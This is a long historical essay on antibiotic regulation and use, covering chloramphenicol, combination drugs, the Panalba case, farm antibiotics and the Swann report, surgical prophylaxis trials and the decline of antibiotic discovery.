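A doctor who gave chloramphenicol to 100 patients a year would expect to see one death in 300 years. A trial with 1,000 patients would have had about a 3% chance of including even one death. Among four million patients, about 130 deaths a year would be expected. The disease also often appeared weeks or months after treatment, when the patient and doctor might not connect it to the drug.

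The risk of taking chloramphenicol was well worth it for typhoid, which killed perhaps one in ten untreated patients, but not for a cold, because the drug did nothing against the virus. The FDA's warning label made this distinction but could not make doctors follow it. Each of them had seen many patients recover after taking the drug and probably none die of it.

### Fixed-dose combinations

In the mid-1950s several companies were selling much the same broad-spectrum drugs. To stand out, many began selling fixed-dose combinations, which put two or more drugs in one capsule in a set ratio. In 1956 Pfizer launched Sigmamycin, which combined tetracycline with a newer antibiotic, oleandomycin. The company claimed the two worked better together and would slow the growth of resistance.

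The idea was plausible because drug combinations had transformed the treatment of tuberculosis. But doctors treating tuberculosis knew which bacterium was causing the disease, chose the dose of each drug separately and had trials showing that the combination worked better than one drug alone. Doctors used Sigmamycin largely for infections whose cause they had not identified. An unnecessary ingredient exposed the patient to the risk of side effects without any benefit and still selected for resistant bacteria.

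Maxwell Finland, who had documented the rise of resistant infections in Boston, was a leading critic of combination antibiotics. He and other infectious-disease specialists complained that companies relied on laboratory tests and testimonials from doctors. They wanted controlled trials that compared each new combination with an established treatment. Scott Podolsky, a historian of medicine, argues in *The Antibiotic Era* (2015) that this campaign did much to make the controlled trial the standard of proof for medicines in general.

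The critics also had reason to distrust the regulator. Henry Welch, head of the FDA's antibiotics division, opened a 1956 conference by announcing "a third era" of antibiotic treatment based on combinations. Pfizer had supplied the phrase and used it to advertise Sigmamycin. Senate investigators later found that Welch had earned about $287,000 from antibiotics journals that depended on drug companies for advertising and bulk orders of reprints. He resigned in 1960. Another Sigmamycin advertisement displayed the business cards of doctors who supposedly recommended it, but a journalist who tried to contact the doctors found that they did not exist.

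### The 1962 law and Panalba

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He was mainly interested in high prices and patents, but specialists also testified that companies were selling drugs without good evidence that they worked. His bill made little progress until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market under the safety rule of 1938. Congress still passed a law that went well beyond safety.

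The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug did what they claimed. This evidence had to come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The amendments also gave the FDA control over prescription drug advertising.

Antibiotics had been under a limited effectiveness rule since 1945, when Congress added Section 507 to the drug law and required the FDA to certify batches of penicillin. Maliha (2018), in *Obsolete to Useful to Obsolete Once Again*, calls this one of the agency's first attempts to regulate effectiveness and thinks it helped people accept broader regulation. Congress later extended certification to other antibiotics. The combination drugs had passed through this system, but batch tests could show only that a capsule contained the stated amount of an active drug, not that patients did better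 on two drugs than on one.

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review them. Thirty panels of specialists examined more than 3,000 products. They rated many antibiotic mixtures "ineffective as a fixed combination", meaning that nobody had shown the mixtures to be better than their ingredients used separately.

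One of these was Panalba, a mixture of tetracycline and novobiocin that the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. It brought in about $18 million a year. As many as one patient in five had an allergic reaction to novobiocin, which could also damage the liver and blood. In late 1968 the FDA proposed to take Panalba off the market. Upjohn demanded a hearing and pointed out that thousands of doctors had prescribed the drug for years and were satisfied with it.

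FDA inspectors then found trials in Upjohn's files, some several years old, in which Panalba had done no better than tetracycline alone and sometimes worse. Robert Finch, the health secretary, had at first been willing to let sales continue until a hearing, but changed his mind as a congressional committee began to investigate. Upjohn sued, but in 1970 a federal appeals court ruled against it, holding that wide use and commercial success were not substantial evidence that a drug worked. Panalba left the market after thirteen years on sale.

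The doctors who defended Panalba were not necessarily careless. Most of their patients would have recovered with tetracycline alone or with no drug, so without a controlled comparison no doctor could tell from a recovery whether novobiocin had contributed.

The trials needed to meet the new standard took companies time and money. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs without improving their quality. His estimate is open to question, since the number had started to fall before 1962. As for resistance, the law removed some antibiotics that patients did not need, but doctors could still overuse any drug that had passed its trials.

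### Penicillin for pigs

In 1949 Thomas Jukes and E. L. Stokstad of Lederle Laboratories, an American drug company, were looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed. They tried the waste from making chlortetracycline, an antibiotic the company sold as Aureomycin. According to *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry*, chickens fed this waste grew much faster than expected, and traces of the antibiotic turned out to be the cause. Nobody knew quite why, but a common theory was that the drug killed gut bacteria that held back growth.

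The FDA approved antibiotics as feed additives in 1951, and American farmers could use them without a veterinary prescription. By 1953 about a quarter of manufactured feed in the United States contained antibiotics.

In Britain the Penicillin Act blocked farmers from freely adding penicillin to animal feed. Kirchhelle (2018), in *Swann Song*, shows from government files that officials did more than farmers to change it. Britain was short of meat and of the foreign currency to buy it, and faster-growing pigs would need less imported feed. Early British feeding experiments were disappointing, and in 1952 a Ministry of Health official warned that the Act was meant to prevent the indiscriminate use that would produce resistant strains. But experts at the ministerial meetings called the risk to health negligible. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, said that doctors and vets could turn to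 other antibiotics if penicillin stopped working.

The government's bill of 1953 extended prescription-only control to drugs outside the Penicillin Act, especially isoniazid, which anyone could then buy from a chemist. But it also let ministers exempt antibiotics in animal feed. Hansard (1953) records that Iain Macleod, the health minister, began by listing the dangers of inexpert use, the first of which was that inadequate doses could produce resistant strains. A few minutes later he recommended giving pigs between 2 and 20 parts of antibiotic per million parts of feed.

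Macleod saw two dangers in this: the meat might harm people who ate it, and a black market in penicillin might develop. The Medical Research Council had assured him that the meat was harmless. In February, members of the House of Lords had asked almost entirely about the same dangers, including whether pork might trigger penicillin allergy.

Barnett Stross, a doctor and Labour MP, was the only member in the May debate to clearly describe the danger of resistant bacteria. If pigs ate antibiotics regularly, he said, resistant types might thrive in their guts, and if these spread to people, "we may find ourselves in trouble". He still welcomed the bill. By his figures, penicillin got a pig to market 12 days sooner and saved 46 pounds of feed, while Aureomycin saved 25 days and 68 pounds. The bill passed in July without amendment.

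### Was the decision reasonable at the time?

In 1953 scientists generally believed that a bacterium passed resistance only to its descendants. Resistance in a pig herd therefore seemed a local problem, because the resistant bacteria themselves would have to travel from farm to hospital, and susceptible ones would outcompete them once the farmer stopped using the drug. Kirchhelle considers this belief the decisive reason for the relaxed attitude of the 1950s. It would be unfair to blame ministers for not knowing that gut bacteria could pass resistance genes to other species of bacteria.

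But the theory did not make the plan safe. Resistant bacteria could still pass from animals to the people who handled them, as Stross had said, and penicillin and Aureomycin were important medicines. In 1951, American bacteriologists had reported streptomycin-resistant gut bacteria in turkeys fed streptomycin, though British experts seem to have overlooked their work. Braude's argument that doctors could use another drug was also doubtful, since the Chicago staphylococci had become resistant to erythromycin within six months.

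Given Britain's shortage of meat and the advice ministers had received, it was therefore reasonable to try antibiotics in feed, but not to release them nationwide with no plan to look for resistance. The agriculture minister privately called the policy a medical experiment, but nobody was collecting the results. The belief that resistance would fade once farmers stopped using the drugs justified a trial only if someone was checking for resistance and would know when to stop. A time limit like the one Mellor had proposed for the Penicillin Act would have forced Parliament to decide whether to continue.

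### From the farm to the Swann report

Sales of feed containing antibiotics rose from about 69,000 tons in 1954 to 446,000 tons in 1959. By 1963 animals consumed roughly 44% of the antibiotics used in Britain. Inspectors checked shops but could not control what farmers did with drugs they had bought legally. Some farmers used high doses to make up for poor conditions.

The veterinary researcher Herbert Williams Smith was among the first in Britain to look for the consequences of giving livestock antibiotics in their feed. He and a colleague had great difficulty finding farms that used no antibiotics for comparison. In 1960 he reported that 67% of pigs on tetracycline feed carried tetracycline-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*. Of 50 people who looked after chickens on medicated feed, 30% carried penicillin-resistant staphylococci and 14% carried tetracycline-resistant ones. Phage typing showed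 that people and animals carried largely the same strains, but not whether the bacteria had spread from animals to people or from people to animals.

From 1960 to 1962, a committee under Lord Netherthorpe, a former president of the National Farmers' Union, reviewed the use of antibiotics in animal feed. Braude, now a member, asked Smith for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria from farms had harmed anyone, and Smith had none. The committee left the existing rules in place and proposed allowing antibiotics in calf feed as well, but it recommended that any new growth promoter be a drug with no medical use.

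In 1965, Naomi Datta and E. S. Anderson showed that *Salmonella typhimurium*, a common cause of food poisoning, could pass on resistance to ampicillin, a newer penicillin, through plasmids. Anderson ran a national laboratory for gut infections, which was also receiving more and more samples of one strain, Type 29. The table combines samples from people and animals.

| November to April | *S. typhimurium* samples | Type 29 | Type 29 resistant to drugs |
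| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1961–62 | 882 | 9 | 0 |
| 1962–63 | 926 | 6 | 1 |
| 1963–64 | 825 | 91 | 87 |
| 1964–65 | 2,109 | 800 | 784 |

Type 29 samples from people rose from 8 to 151 over the same years. Because the strain resisted several drugs, a farmer who used any one of them helped spread resistance to all of them. Anderson argued that constant use of tetracycline had in this way encouraged resistance to many other drugs.

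Investigators traced most of the resistant outbreaks to one calf dealer in Sussex, who sold week-old animals with six-week feeding kits containing antibiotics. Growth promoters were not yet legal for calves, so the resistance must have come from illegal use or from drugs that vets had prescribed to treat and prevent disease. The type 29 outbreaks were good evidence that antibiotics on farms could harm people, but weak evidence against the low-dose feeds that Parliament had allowed in 1953.

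Ministries and professions argued over the next review for more than two years. Fifteen babies died in an outbreak of resistant *E. coli* around Middlesbrough in late 1967, and thirty more died of resistant gut infections in Manchester hospitals about a year later. Nobody proved that the bacteria in either outbreak came from farms, and poor hospital hygiene had helped the first one spread, but the Middlesbrough deaths forced officials to act. In 1968 they appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. They left out Anderson, who had campaigned in the newspapers and whom the agriculture ministry considered too partisan.

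The Swann report of November 1969 concluded that antibiotics on farms had harmed human health and that the government should not wait for more research. It recommended that farmers should need a prescription to buy penicillin or tetracycline feeds for growth, and that only drugs with little or no medical use should remain freely available as growth promoters. The ban took effect in 1971. The European Economic Community had adopted nearly identical rules in 1970, and *Toxic confusion*, a history of West German regulation, says the report put significant pressure on other European governments. The European Union did not ban all antibiotic growth promoters until 2006.

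The Swann committee's restrictions did not fit the problem Anderson had found. Farmers could still get penicillin or tetracycline from vets, at higher doses, and vets earned a 50% markup on the drugs they sold. The committee wrote that there was hardly any excuse for giving antibiotics to animals when no infection was present, but it proposed no enforceable limit. It also left vets free to prescribe chloramphenicol, which doctors needed for typhoid, though it admitted that this decision might prove mistaken. Some growth promoters that were considered non-medical also turned out to select for resistance to medical drugs.

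Kirchhelle attributes these gaps to a committee system that sought terms every profession could accept. Farmers kept their drugs, vets gained control over more of them, and doctors got a ban they could cite. The government never gave the new advisory committee funds or real power, and it dropped plans to monitor meat for resistant bacteria. Ten years after the report, British farms were using more antibiotics than before. In 1980 Williams Smith published "Why Has Swann Failed?" in the *British Medical Journal*.

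## Antibiotics given before the incision: failed trials, then proof, 1950 to today

In 1948 the bacteriologist Mary Barber objected to doctors giving penicillin so freely to prevent infection. Many surgeons kept doing so through the 1950s, although most trials found no benefit. Antibiotics could prevent wound infections, but surgeons usually gave the first dose after the operation, when it was too late. An experiment on guinea pigs revealed the mistake in 1961. Over the next twenty years, trials in patients showed that a well-timed dose prevented a great many infections in bowel surgery but very few in most clean operations.

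### Why the trials of the 1950s found no benefit

*Topical antibiotics and neurosurgery* (Alves and Godoy, 2010) describes two encouraging early reports, in which the antibiotic reached the wound before the surgeon closed it. In 1947 Hugh Cairns, who had tested penicillin on soldiers in North Africa, and two colleagues reported blowing a powder of penicillin and a sulfonamide into the wound in 670 brain and spine operations. Infections followed 0.9% of these operations, compared with 4.4% before they used the powder. In 1958 the neurosurgeon R. M. Gibson reported 3 infections in 250 operations with an antibiotic spray and 18 in the 250 before it. Chance does not explain a gap that large, but these were before-and-after comparisons, so anything else that had changed in the operating room could have contributed.

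Surgeons who gave antibiotics by mouth or injection often started them in the recovery room. Woods and Dellinger (1998), in *Current Guidelines for Antibiotic Prophylaxis of Surgical Wounds*, report that clinical trials in the 1950s found either no benefit or more infections in the treated patients. Nichols (2001), in *Preventing surgical site infections*, faults these trials because the researchers started antibiotics too late, did not assign patients at random, knew who had received the drug, chose unsuitable drugs and continued them for too long.

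Researchers also mixed operations with very different infection risks in the same trial, according to Fry's *The Prevention of Surgical Site Infection in Elective Colon Surgery* (2013). Suppose, for illustration, that a drug halves the infection rate in every kind of surgery, and that without it 40% of colon patients and 1.5% of hernia patients get an infection. In a trial with 10 colon patients and 90 hernia patients in each group, the expected result is about five infections without the drug and three with it, a difference that chance often produces. With 100 colon patients in each group, the expected result is 40 infections without the drug and 20 with it, a difference that chance rarely produces.

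These late courses of antibiotics still selected for resistant bacteria. For more than a decade, surgical patients and the people around them faced this harm from prophylaxis and got little of its benefit.

### Why treated patients had more infections in 1964

In 1964 the US National Research Council published a study of ultraviolet lamps, which kill bacteria in operating-room air. Surgeons at five university centres took part. Patients who had received antibiotics had more wound infections than those who had not, and some surgeons concluded that preventive antibiotics were harmful.

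The study could not support that conclusion because its organisers did not control who received antibiotics, as Lennard and Dellinger (1981) point out in *Prophylactic Antibiotics in Surgery*. Surgeons decided for themselves, and they had good reason to choose the patients most likely to get an infection. About 5% of clean wounds became infected, compared with almost 30% of "dirty" ones, such as those of patients with pus or a perforated bowel.

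The table shows how a useful drug can look harmful in such a study. It uses those two infection rates for untreated patients, but the patient numbers are invented, and it assumes that the drug prevents half of all infections.

| Type of wound | Given antibiotics | Infections | Not given antibiotics | Infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 1,800 | 90 (5%) |
| Dirty | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
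| All | 600 | 65 (10.8%) | 1,900 | 120 (6.3%) |

The treated patients do better in each row, but worse overall, because most of them had dirty wounds.

Sorting patients by type of wound only partly solves this problem, because surgeons also consider age, general health and the length of the operation. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summarises a later study of 1,223 clean operations at a city hospital. Even in the lowest-risk group, infections were more common with antibiotics (four of 427 patients, or 0.94%) than without (one of 414, or 0.2%). With so few infections, chance could explain the difference as easily as the surgeons' choices could.

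Lennard and Dellinger argue for prophylaxis using results from Cincinnati, one of the five centres. Surgeons there gave antibiotics appropriately from 1959 to 1962, and 3.0% of their patients had wound infections, compared with 7.4% across the five centres. But Cincinnati may also have had healthier patients, better technique or less thorough follow-up. Researchers needed to assign the drug at random, and for such a trial to be useful, they first had to know when to give it.

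### Burke's guinea pigs

The Boston surgeon John Burke tested the timing of antibiotics by controlling the moment of infection. He injected penicillin-susceptible *Staphylococcus aureus* into the skin of guinea pigs and gave each animal a single dose of penicillin at a chosen time before or after the injection. For comparison, he gave some animals live bacteria without penicillin and others killed bacteria.

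When Burke gave penicillin before the bacteria or shortly afterwards, the sore looked the same under the microscope as one caused by dead bacteria. The animal had reacted to the injection, but the bacteria had done no further damage. When he waited three hours, the sore was the same as in animals given no penicillin, according to Woods and Dellinger. In between, it was smaller than in untreated animals, but larger the longer he waited. Burke called the early period, when penicillin still helped, the "decisive period". Later accounts disagree about when the drug stopped helping. Fry says after more than two hours, and Lennard and Dellinger say after four or more.

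Fry explains why the same dose does so little when given later. Injured tissue leaks fluid containing the proteins that make blood clot, and these form a mesh of fibrin that traps bacteria. A drug already in the fluid is inside the mesh with the bacteria, but one that arrives later can hardly get in. After the surgeon closes the wound, swelling also squeezes the small blood vessels around it, so less of the drug reaches the wound's edges.

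In Burke's experiment all the bacteria arrived at once, whereas in an operation they enter from the first cut until the surgeon closes the wound. A dose given in the recovery room after a three-hour operation is therefore too late for the earliest bacteria, though it might still work against some of the last. The experiment also tested only one drug against one species of bacteria that the drug could kill, so it did not prove that earlier doses would help patients.

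### Proof in patients

In 1964, the surgeons Harvey Bernard and William Cole reported a randomised trial of antibiotics against a placebo in operations on the stomach and bowel. Patients who received antibiotics had fewer infections. Nichols credits the result to the surgeons' choice of patients and drugs and to good timing.

Hiram Polk and Juan Lopez-Mayor followed in 1969 with a trial in which about half the operations were on the colon. They gave one dose of cephaloridine, a relative of penicillin, before the incision and only two more, 5 and 12 hours after the first. Treated patients had significantly fewer wound infections. Because the surgeons had corrected several of the earlier mistakes at once, their trial could not show how much of the improvement came from timing.

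Harlan Stone and his colleagues tested timing directly in patients having stomach, gallbladder or colon operations. One group received cefazolin, a similar drug, starting 8 to 12 hours before surgery, another starting one hour before, and a third starting one to four hours afterwards. A fourth group received none. Both groups treated before surgery had significantly fewer infections than the others. Patients who started afterwards did no better than those who received nothing. When patients treated before surgery did get infections, the bacteria were usually resistant to cefazolin.

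Colon surgery patients had the most to gain from antibiotics. A gram of material from the lower colon can contain close to a trillion bacteria of about 600 species, and some escape however carefully the surgeon works. In the 1930s, more than 80% of patients had an infected incision after part of their colon was removed, and 10–12% died, according to a historical review cited by Fry. Surgeons tried to clean the bowel beforehand with laxatives, but the material left behind was just as full of bacteria. They then added oral antibiotics that mostly stay in the gut.

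For years surgeons chose drugs that killed *E. coli* and its relatives but not anaerobes, bacteria that grow without oxygen and are very numerous in the colon. A surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota compared three treatments in 200 operations. Infections developed in 43% of patients given a placebo, 41% of those given neomycin alone, and 5% of those given neomycin with tetracycline, which also worked against anaerobes. Researchers at US veterans' hospitals obtained a similar result in 1977 with neomycin and erythromycin. None of their treated patients had a leak where the surgeon had joined the bowel, compared with 10% of the placebo group. Such leaks can be fatal because they can flood the abdomen with bowel bacteria.

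*A survey of clinical trials of antibiotic prophylaxis in colon surgery* (Baum, Anish and colleagues, 1981) pooled 26 trials published since 1965. The table shows its result alongside those of the two bowel-preparation trials and a later Canadian trial, in which every patient had antibiotics by injection and half also took them by mouth.

| Evidence | Infections in comparison group | Infections with the added antibiotics | Prevented per 1,000 operations |
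| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baum and colleagues, pooled trials | 36% | 22% | 140 |
| Mayo Clinic, two drugs by mouth | 43% | 5% | 380 |
| US veterans' hospitals, two drugs by mouth | 35% | 9% | 260 |
| Canadian trial, drugs by mouth added to injection | 17% | 5% | 120 |

The pooled benefit is probably smaller than in the best trials because some of the 26 used drugs that missed important bacteria.

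In the pooled trials, 11.2% of patients died without antibiotics and 4.5% died with them, a difference of 67 deaths per 1,000 operations. That difference is hard to take at face value, because it implies one death avoided for every two wound infections prevented, and most wound infections do not kill. Antibiotics could also have prevented some deaths by preventing leaks and abscesses inside the abdomen, but their true effect on deaths may well have been smaller. The case for prophylaxis was still strong enough for Baum and colleagues to conclude that researchers should stop leaving control groups untreated.

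### How much a clean operation gains

The same drug prevents far fewer infections when few would have occurred anyway:

infections prevented per 1,000 operations = 1,000 × infection rate without the drug × share of infections the drug prevents

In Baum's pooled trials, antibiotics prevented about 39% of infections. At the 36% infection rate for colon surgery, that is about 140 infections prevented per 1,000 operations (1,000 × 36% × 39%). Lennard and Dellinger give an infection rate of 1–2% for planned hernia repair. At 1.5%, the same 39% reduction would prevent about six infections per 1,000 operations. Surgeons would have to treat about 170 hernia patients to prevent one infection, compared with seven colon patients.

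The 39% comes from bowel surgery and may not hold for hernias, but another estimate is similar. Clean operations account for about 40% of all wound infections, and Woods and Dellinger cite an estimate that giving antibiotics before every clean operation would reduce all wound infections by 17%. That implies preventing about 43% of infections after clean surgery.

Lennard and Dellinger advised against antibiotics for planned hernia repair because about 4.5% of patients who take antibiotics have side effects. At that rate, treating 1,000 patients would cause side effects in 45 and prevent infection in six. Comparing the two counts overstates the harm, because most side effects are milder than an infected wound and a single dose probably causes fewer of them than a full course. Even so, the drugs add little, because the operation was already fairly safe without them.

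### Clean air and artificial joints

Joint replacement is also a clean operation, but an infection can ruin the result. Bacteria settle on the metal, plastic or cement, where the body's defences cannot easily remove them, and the surgeon may have to take the artificial joint out. A small reduction in risk therefore matters much more than it does in hernia repair.

John Charnley, the English surgeon who developed the modern hip replacement, reduced deep infections from more than 10% to less than 1% between 1959 and 1970 without preventive antibiotics. He blew filtered air rapidly down over the patient and dressed his team in suits whose exhaust drew away the bacteria the staff shed. Lidwell, Elson and colleagues (1987), in *Ultraclean air and antibiotics for prevention of postoperative infection*, explain that Charnley avoided antibiotics because he shared a common belief that they might increase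 infections. They trace this belief to the 1964 report.

Charnley had improved his surgical technique over the same years, so his results could not show how much the clean air had contributed. Lidwell, in *Clean air at operation and subsequent sepsis in the joint*, adds that other surgeons reported equally low infection rates in ordinary operating rooms, usually with antibiotics.

Britain's Medical Research Council therefore organised a trial at 15 British and 4 Swedish hospitals, covering more than 8,000 hip and knee replacements from 1975 to 1979. Each surgeon's patients were randomly assigned to an ordinary operating room or one with ultraclean air. *Effect of ultraclean air in operating rooms on deep sepsis* (Lidwell, Lowbury and colleagues, 1982) reports confirmed deep infections in 63 of 4,133 patients (1.5%) in ordinary rooms and 23 of 3,922 (0.6%) in ultraclean ones. In the ordinary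 rooms, about 95% of the bacteria reaching the wound had come through the air, some of them by way of instruments and gloves. For joint replacement, then, Lister was partly right to blame airborne germs, although surgeons had largely come to blame contact instead.

The organisers did not assign antibiotics at random, but they recorded who received them.

| Operating room | Deep infections without antibiotics | Deep infections with antibiotics | Difference per 1,000 operations |
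| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary air | 39 of 1,161 (3.4%) | 24 of 2,968 (0.8%) | 26 |
| Ultraclean air, ordinary clothing | 8 of 516 (1.6%) | 9 of 1,279 (0.7%) | 8 |
| Ultraclean air, exhaust suits or patient isolator | 5 of 544 (0.9%) | 1 of 1,584 (0.1%) | 9 |

Antibiotics in ordinary air gave about the same infection rate as the cleanest air without antibiotics, and using both worked better than either alone. Lidwell and colleagues found that the effects multiplied. Antibiotics reduced the infection rate to about a quarter, and the cleanest air reduced it to between a quarter and a fifth. Together they would reduce a rate of 3.4% to about 0.2%, or three infections in 1,584 operations. The trial recorded one infection, a difference that could be due to chance.

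Hospitals that used antibiotics routinely may have differed from the rest in other ways. At five hospitals where surgeons gave antibiotics to only some patients, infections were 2.5 times as common in patients who didn't receive them, compared with four times as common overall. The surgeons had probably chosen higher-risk patients for the drugs, which would hide part of the benefit. A randomised French trial avoided both problems. Hip patients who received a placebo had 3.5 times as many infections as those who received cefazolin, so antibiotics probably caused most of the difference in the British and Swedish figures.

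Among patients who received antibiotics, ultraclean air made almost no difference when staff wore ordinary clothing. This may help explain why later studies, in which most patients received antibiotics, generally found no advantage in ultraclean air. In 2016 the WHO advised against using it to prevent infection in joint replacement.

Some hospitals killed bacteria in the air with ultraviolet lamps instead. *Use of Ultraviolet C-Radiation Therapy in Trauma and Orthopaedics*, a review from January 2026, combines two studies of joint replacement. In first-time hip and knee operations, the infection rate fell from 2.2% (33 of 1,525) before the lamps to 0.5% (36 of 7,425) afterwards. Like Charnley's figures, these compare operations before and after a change, and other precautions may have improved too.

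Charnley replaced joints with few infections and no prophylactic antibiotics, so the operation was possible without them, contrary to what is often said. But he needed unusual equipment and discipline. A dose of cefazolin is cheap and works in an ordinary operating room, so many more hospitals could do the operation at an acceptable risk.

### What surgery would lose if the drugs failed

Teillant and colleagues (2015), in *Potential burden of antibiotic resistance on surgery and cancer chemotherapy antibiotic prophylaxis*, estimated what would happen in the United States if prophylaxis became less effective. They studied ten common operations and procedures, along with chemotherapy that weakens the immune system. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the ten included colorectal surgery, caesarean section, hip replacement, appendix removal and prostate biopsy. The researchers took the benefit of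 antibiotics from combined results of earlier trials and calculated the effect of losing part of it. In simplified form:

extra infections = number of procedures × (infection rate without the drug − infection rate with it) × share of the benefit lost

If the drugs lost 10% of their effect, there would be 40,000 more infections and 2,100 more deaths a year. A 30% loss would mean 120,000 more infections and 6,300 more deaths, and a 70% loss would mean 280,000 and 15,000. The estimates rise in proportion to the loss, so complete failure would cause roughly 400,000 more infections and 21,000 more deaths. One Health Trust (2015), a research organisation, puts the number of affected procedures at six million a year, so a 30% loss would mean about 20 extra infections and one extra death per 1,000 procedures. Those deaths would be a serious loss, but most of these procedures would remain possible.

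The 30% figure is a hypothetical scenario. Teillant and colleagues also estimate that 39–51% of the bacteria causing surgical site infections in the United States are already resistant to the usual preventive drugs. Bacteria that cause an infection despite prophylaxis are the ones most likely to be resistant, so this range does not show how much of their effect the drugs have lost.

Suppose 100 patients would get an infection without antibiotics, 10 of them from resistant bacteria. If the drug prevents 80% of the other 90 infections, it prevents 72 and leaves 28. Resistant bacteria cause 10 of those 28, or 36%. Without resistance the drug would have prevented 80 infections, so resistance has reduced its effect by only a tenth.

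The model could overestimate the harm from drug resistance because it assumes that surgeons would keep using the failing drugs, when they could switch to others or cancel operations that were not worth the higher risk. Some of the older trials may also exaggerate how much prophylaxis adds to modern surgery. But the model could also underestimate the harm, because it covers only some procedures and only the prevention of infections. If the drugs for treating infections failed too, more of the infected patients would die.

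Prostate biopsy shows more clearly the harm resistance already does. The doctor often passes the needle through the wall of the rectum, carrying bowel bacteria into the prostate. Teillant and colleagues attribute 13,120 infections a year, or 42% of those after this procedure, to bacteria resistant to the fluoroquinolones, the drugs doctors usually gave beforehand. Doctors can avoid much of the risk by inserting the needle through the skin instead, so they do not always need a new drug when an old one is failing.

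The evidence from colon surgery is harder to interpret. Infection Control Today reports on an analysis of trials in which the infection rate among patients given prophylaxis rose from about 10% in 1980 to about 25% in 2005, even after the researchers allowed for the type of operation and drug. Growing resistance could explain the rise, but so could more careful counting. Fry cites American rates of 3.9% from hospital billing data, 4–10% from a national reporting system, and more than 20% from studies that followed every patient for 30 days. Most of these infections appear after the patient has gone home, so if later trials followed patients for longer, their infection rates would rise even if the drugs worked as well as before.

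Transplants probably depend on antibiotics more than joint replacements do. When Boston surgeons transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954, the recipient's body did not reject it. Most other recipients need drugs that suppress the immune system, usually for life, and many early recipients died of infection. Clean air and sterile instruments cannot protect these patients from bacteria they already carry, and a liver or lung transplant also opens passages where bacteria may live. Antibiotics alone did not make transplants successful. Survival improved greatly in the 1980s with better drugs against rejection, and antibiotics do not treat the viruses and fungi that cause many infections in transplant patients. Teillant's ten procedures do not include transplants, so her estimates leave out some of the patients who depend most on antibiotics.

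### One dose or several days

Burke's experiment suggested that a drug should be in the tissues during the operation, but it did not suggest that patients needed it for days afterwards. Surgeons were more willing to give the drug before the incision than to stop it soon after the operation. Lennard and Dellinger cite a survey at Duke University's hospital in which 64% of antibiotic use in surgical patients was unnecessary or inappropriate. They blame tradition for the habit of continuing prophylaxis for several days.

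Stone also tested the habit of continuing antibiotics after surgery. In stomach and bowel operations, patients who received them only around the time of the operation had no more infections than patients who continued them for five to seven days. McDonald (1998) combined trials from many kinds of major surgery, found no significant advantage in giving more than one dose and recommended a single dose. Since 2016 the WHO has advised against continuing prophylaxis after the operation.

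Patients may need a second dose during a long operation. The body removes half of the cefazolin in about 1.8 hours, so a quarter is left after about 3.6 hours. Fry recommends another dose around then if the wound is still open.

Stopping early also gives resistant bacteria less time to gain an advantage. A single dose seems to carry little such risk for the patient. In a study of low-risk operations reported by Infection Control Today, antibiotics beforehand did not make a resistant infection afterwards more likely. The only factor that raised the risk was an earlier resistant infection. *Tailored Pre-Operative Antibiotic Prophylaxis to Prevent Post-Operative Surgical Site Infections*, a 2024 review, describes evidence that patients who have had an infection after surgery are more likely to have another, even after an unrelated operation. It suggests choosing the drug according to the patient's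 past infections. This could help a patient whose bacteria resist cefazolin, but using stronger drugs for too many people would encourage resistance to those as well.

Surgeons are also still working out which patients can safely go without antibiotics. *The Role of Preoperative Antibiotics in Osteosynthesis of the Hand and Wrist*, published in December 2025, examined 542 patients at a university hospital who had surgery to fix broken bones in the hand or wrist. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of infection were 1.11 times as high without antibiotics as with them. That is almost no difference, but there were only about 20 infections and the margin of error runs from 0.39 to 3.14, so antibiotics could prevent most infections or cause extra ones. By comparison, the organisers of the joint replacement trial had calculated that they needed about 7,500 operations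 to detect a fall in infections from 2% to 1%.

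## Fewer new drugs and more resistance, 1970 to 2026

Between 1940 and the mid-1960s, researchers found most of today's main classes of antibiotic, which are families of drugs that share a chemical structure and attack bacteria in the same way. New classes then became rare, while bacteria continued to develop resistance to the old ones. By 2021 resistance was killing more than a million people a year.

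### Why discovery slowed

Researchers found most early antibiotics with the method Selman Waksman's laboratory had used to discover streptomycin. They grew microbes from soil and looked for any that stopped test bacteria from growing. Chloramphenicol, erythromycin, vancomycin and the tetracyclines all came from one group of soil bacteria, the actinomycetes.

Searching soil microbes for new antibiotics became less productive because the same few substances kept turning up. The microbiologist Richard Baltz estimated that about one soil actinomycete in a hundred makes streptomycin, but fewer than one in a million makes daptomycin, which reached patients in 2003. A team searching for a drug as rare as daptomycin would therefore first find some 10,000 microbes that make streptomycin, and would have to recognise and discard each one. Companies had also searched only a minority of soil microbes,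 because most do not grow on an ordinary laboratory plate.

Chemists continued to develop new antibiotics into the 1980s, mainly by altering existing ones. An altered drug can overcome one form of resistance, as methicillin did, but bacteria have often already been exposed to a similar compound.

In the 1990s companies hoped to do better with genetics. Between 1995 and 2001 GlaxoSmithKline identified genes that bacteria need to survive and ran 70 large screening programmes, most of them to find chemicals that disabled the products of those genes. The programmes yielded five promising leads and no drug. Many chemicals worked on an enzyme in a test tube but could not get into a living bacterium. Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, are the hardest to enter because they have a second, outer membrane and pumps that push drugs back out.

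Scientific difficulty probably started the slowdown, which began while antibiotics were still profitable, and GlaxoSmithKline did not fail for lack of money. Poor sales explain more of what happened later, when most large companies left the field.

### Why a new antibiotic earns so little

A company's income from a drug depends on how long people take it:

income = patients × days of treatment × price per day

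Someone with high cholesterol may take a pill every day for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, while a course of antibiotics often lasts seven days. To earn as much from each patient, a drug company would have to charge about a thousand times as much per day for the antibiotic, even though most competing drugs are old and cheap. Doctors also reserve a good new antibiotic for infections that nothing else will cure, so it sells very little while under patent.

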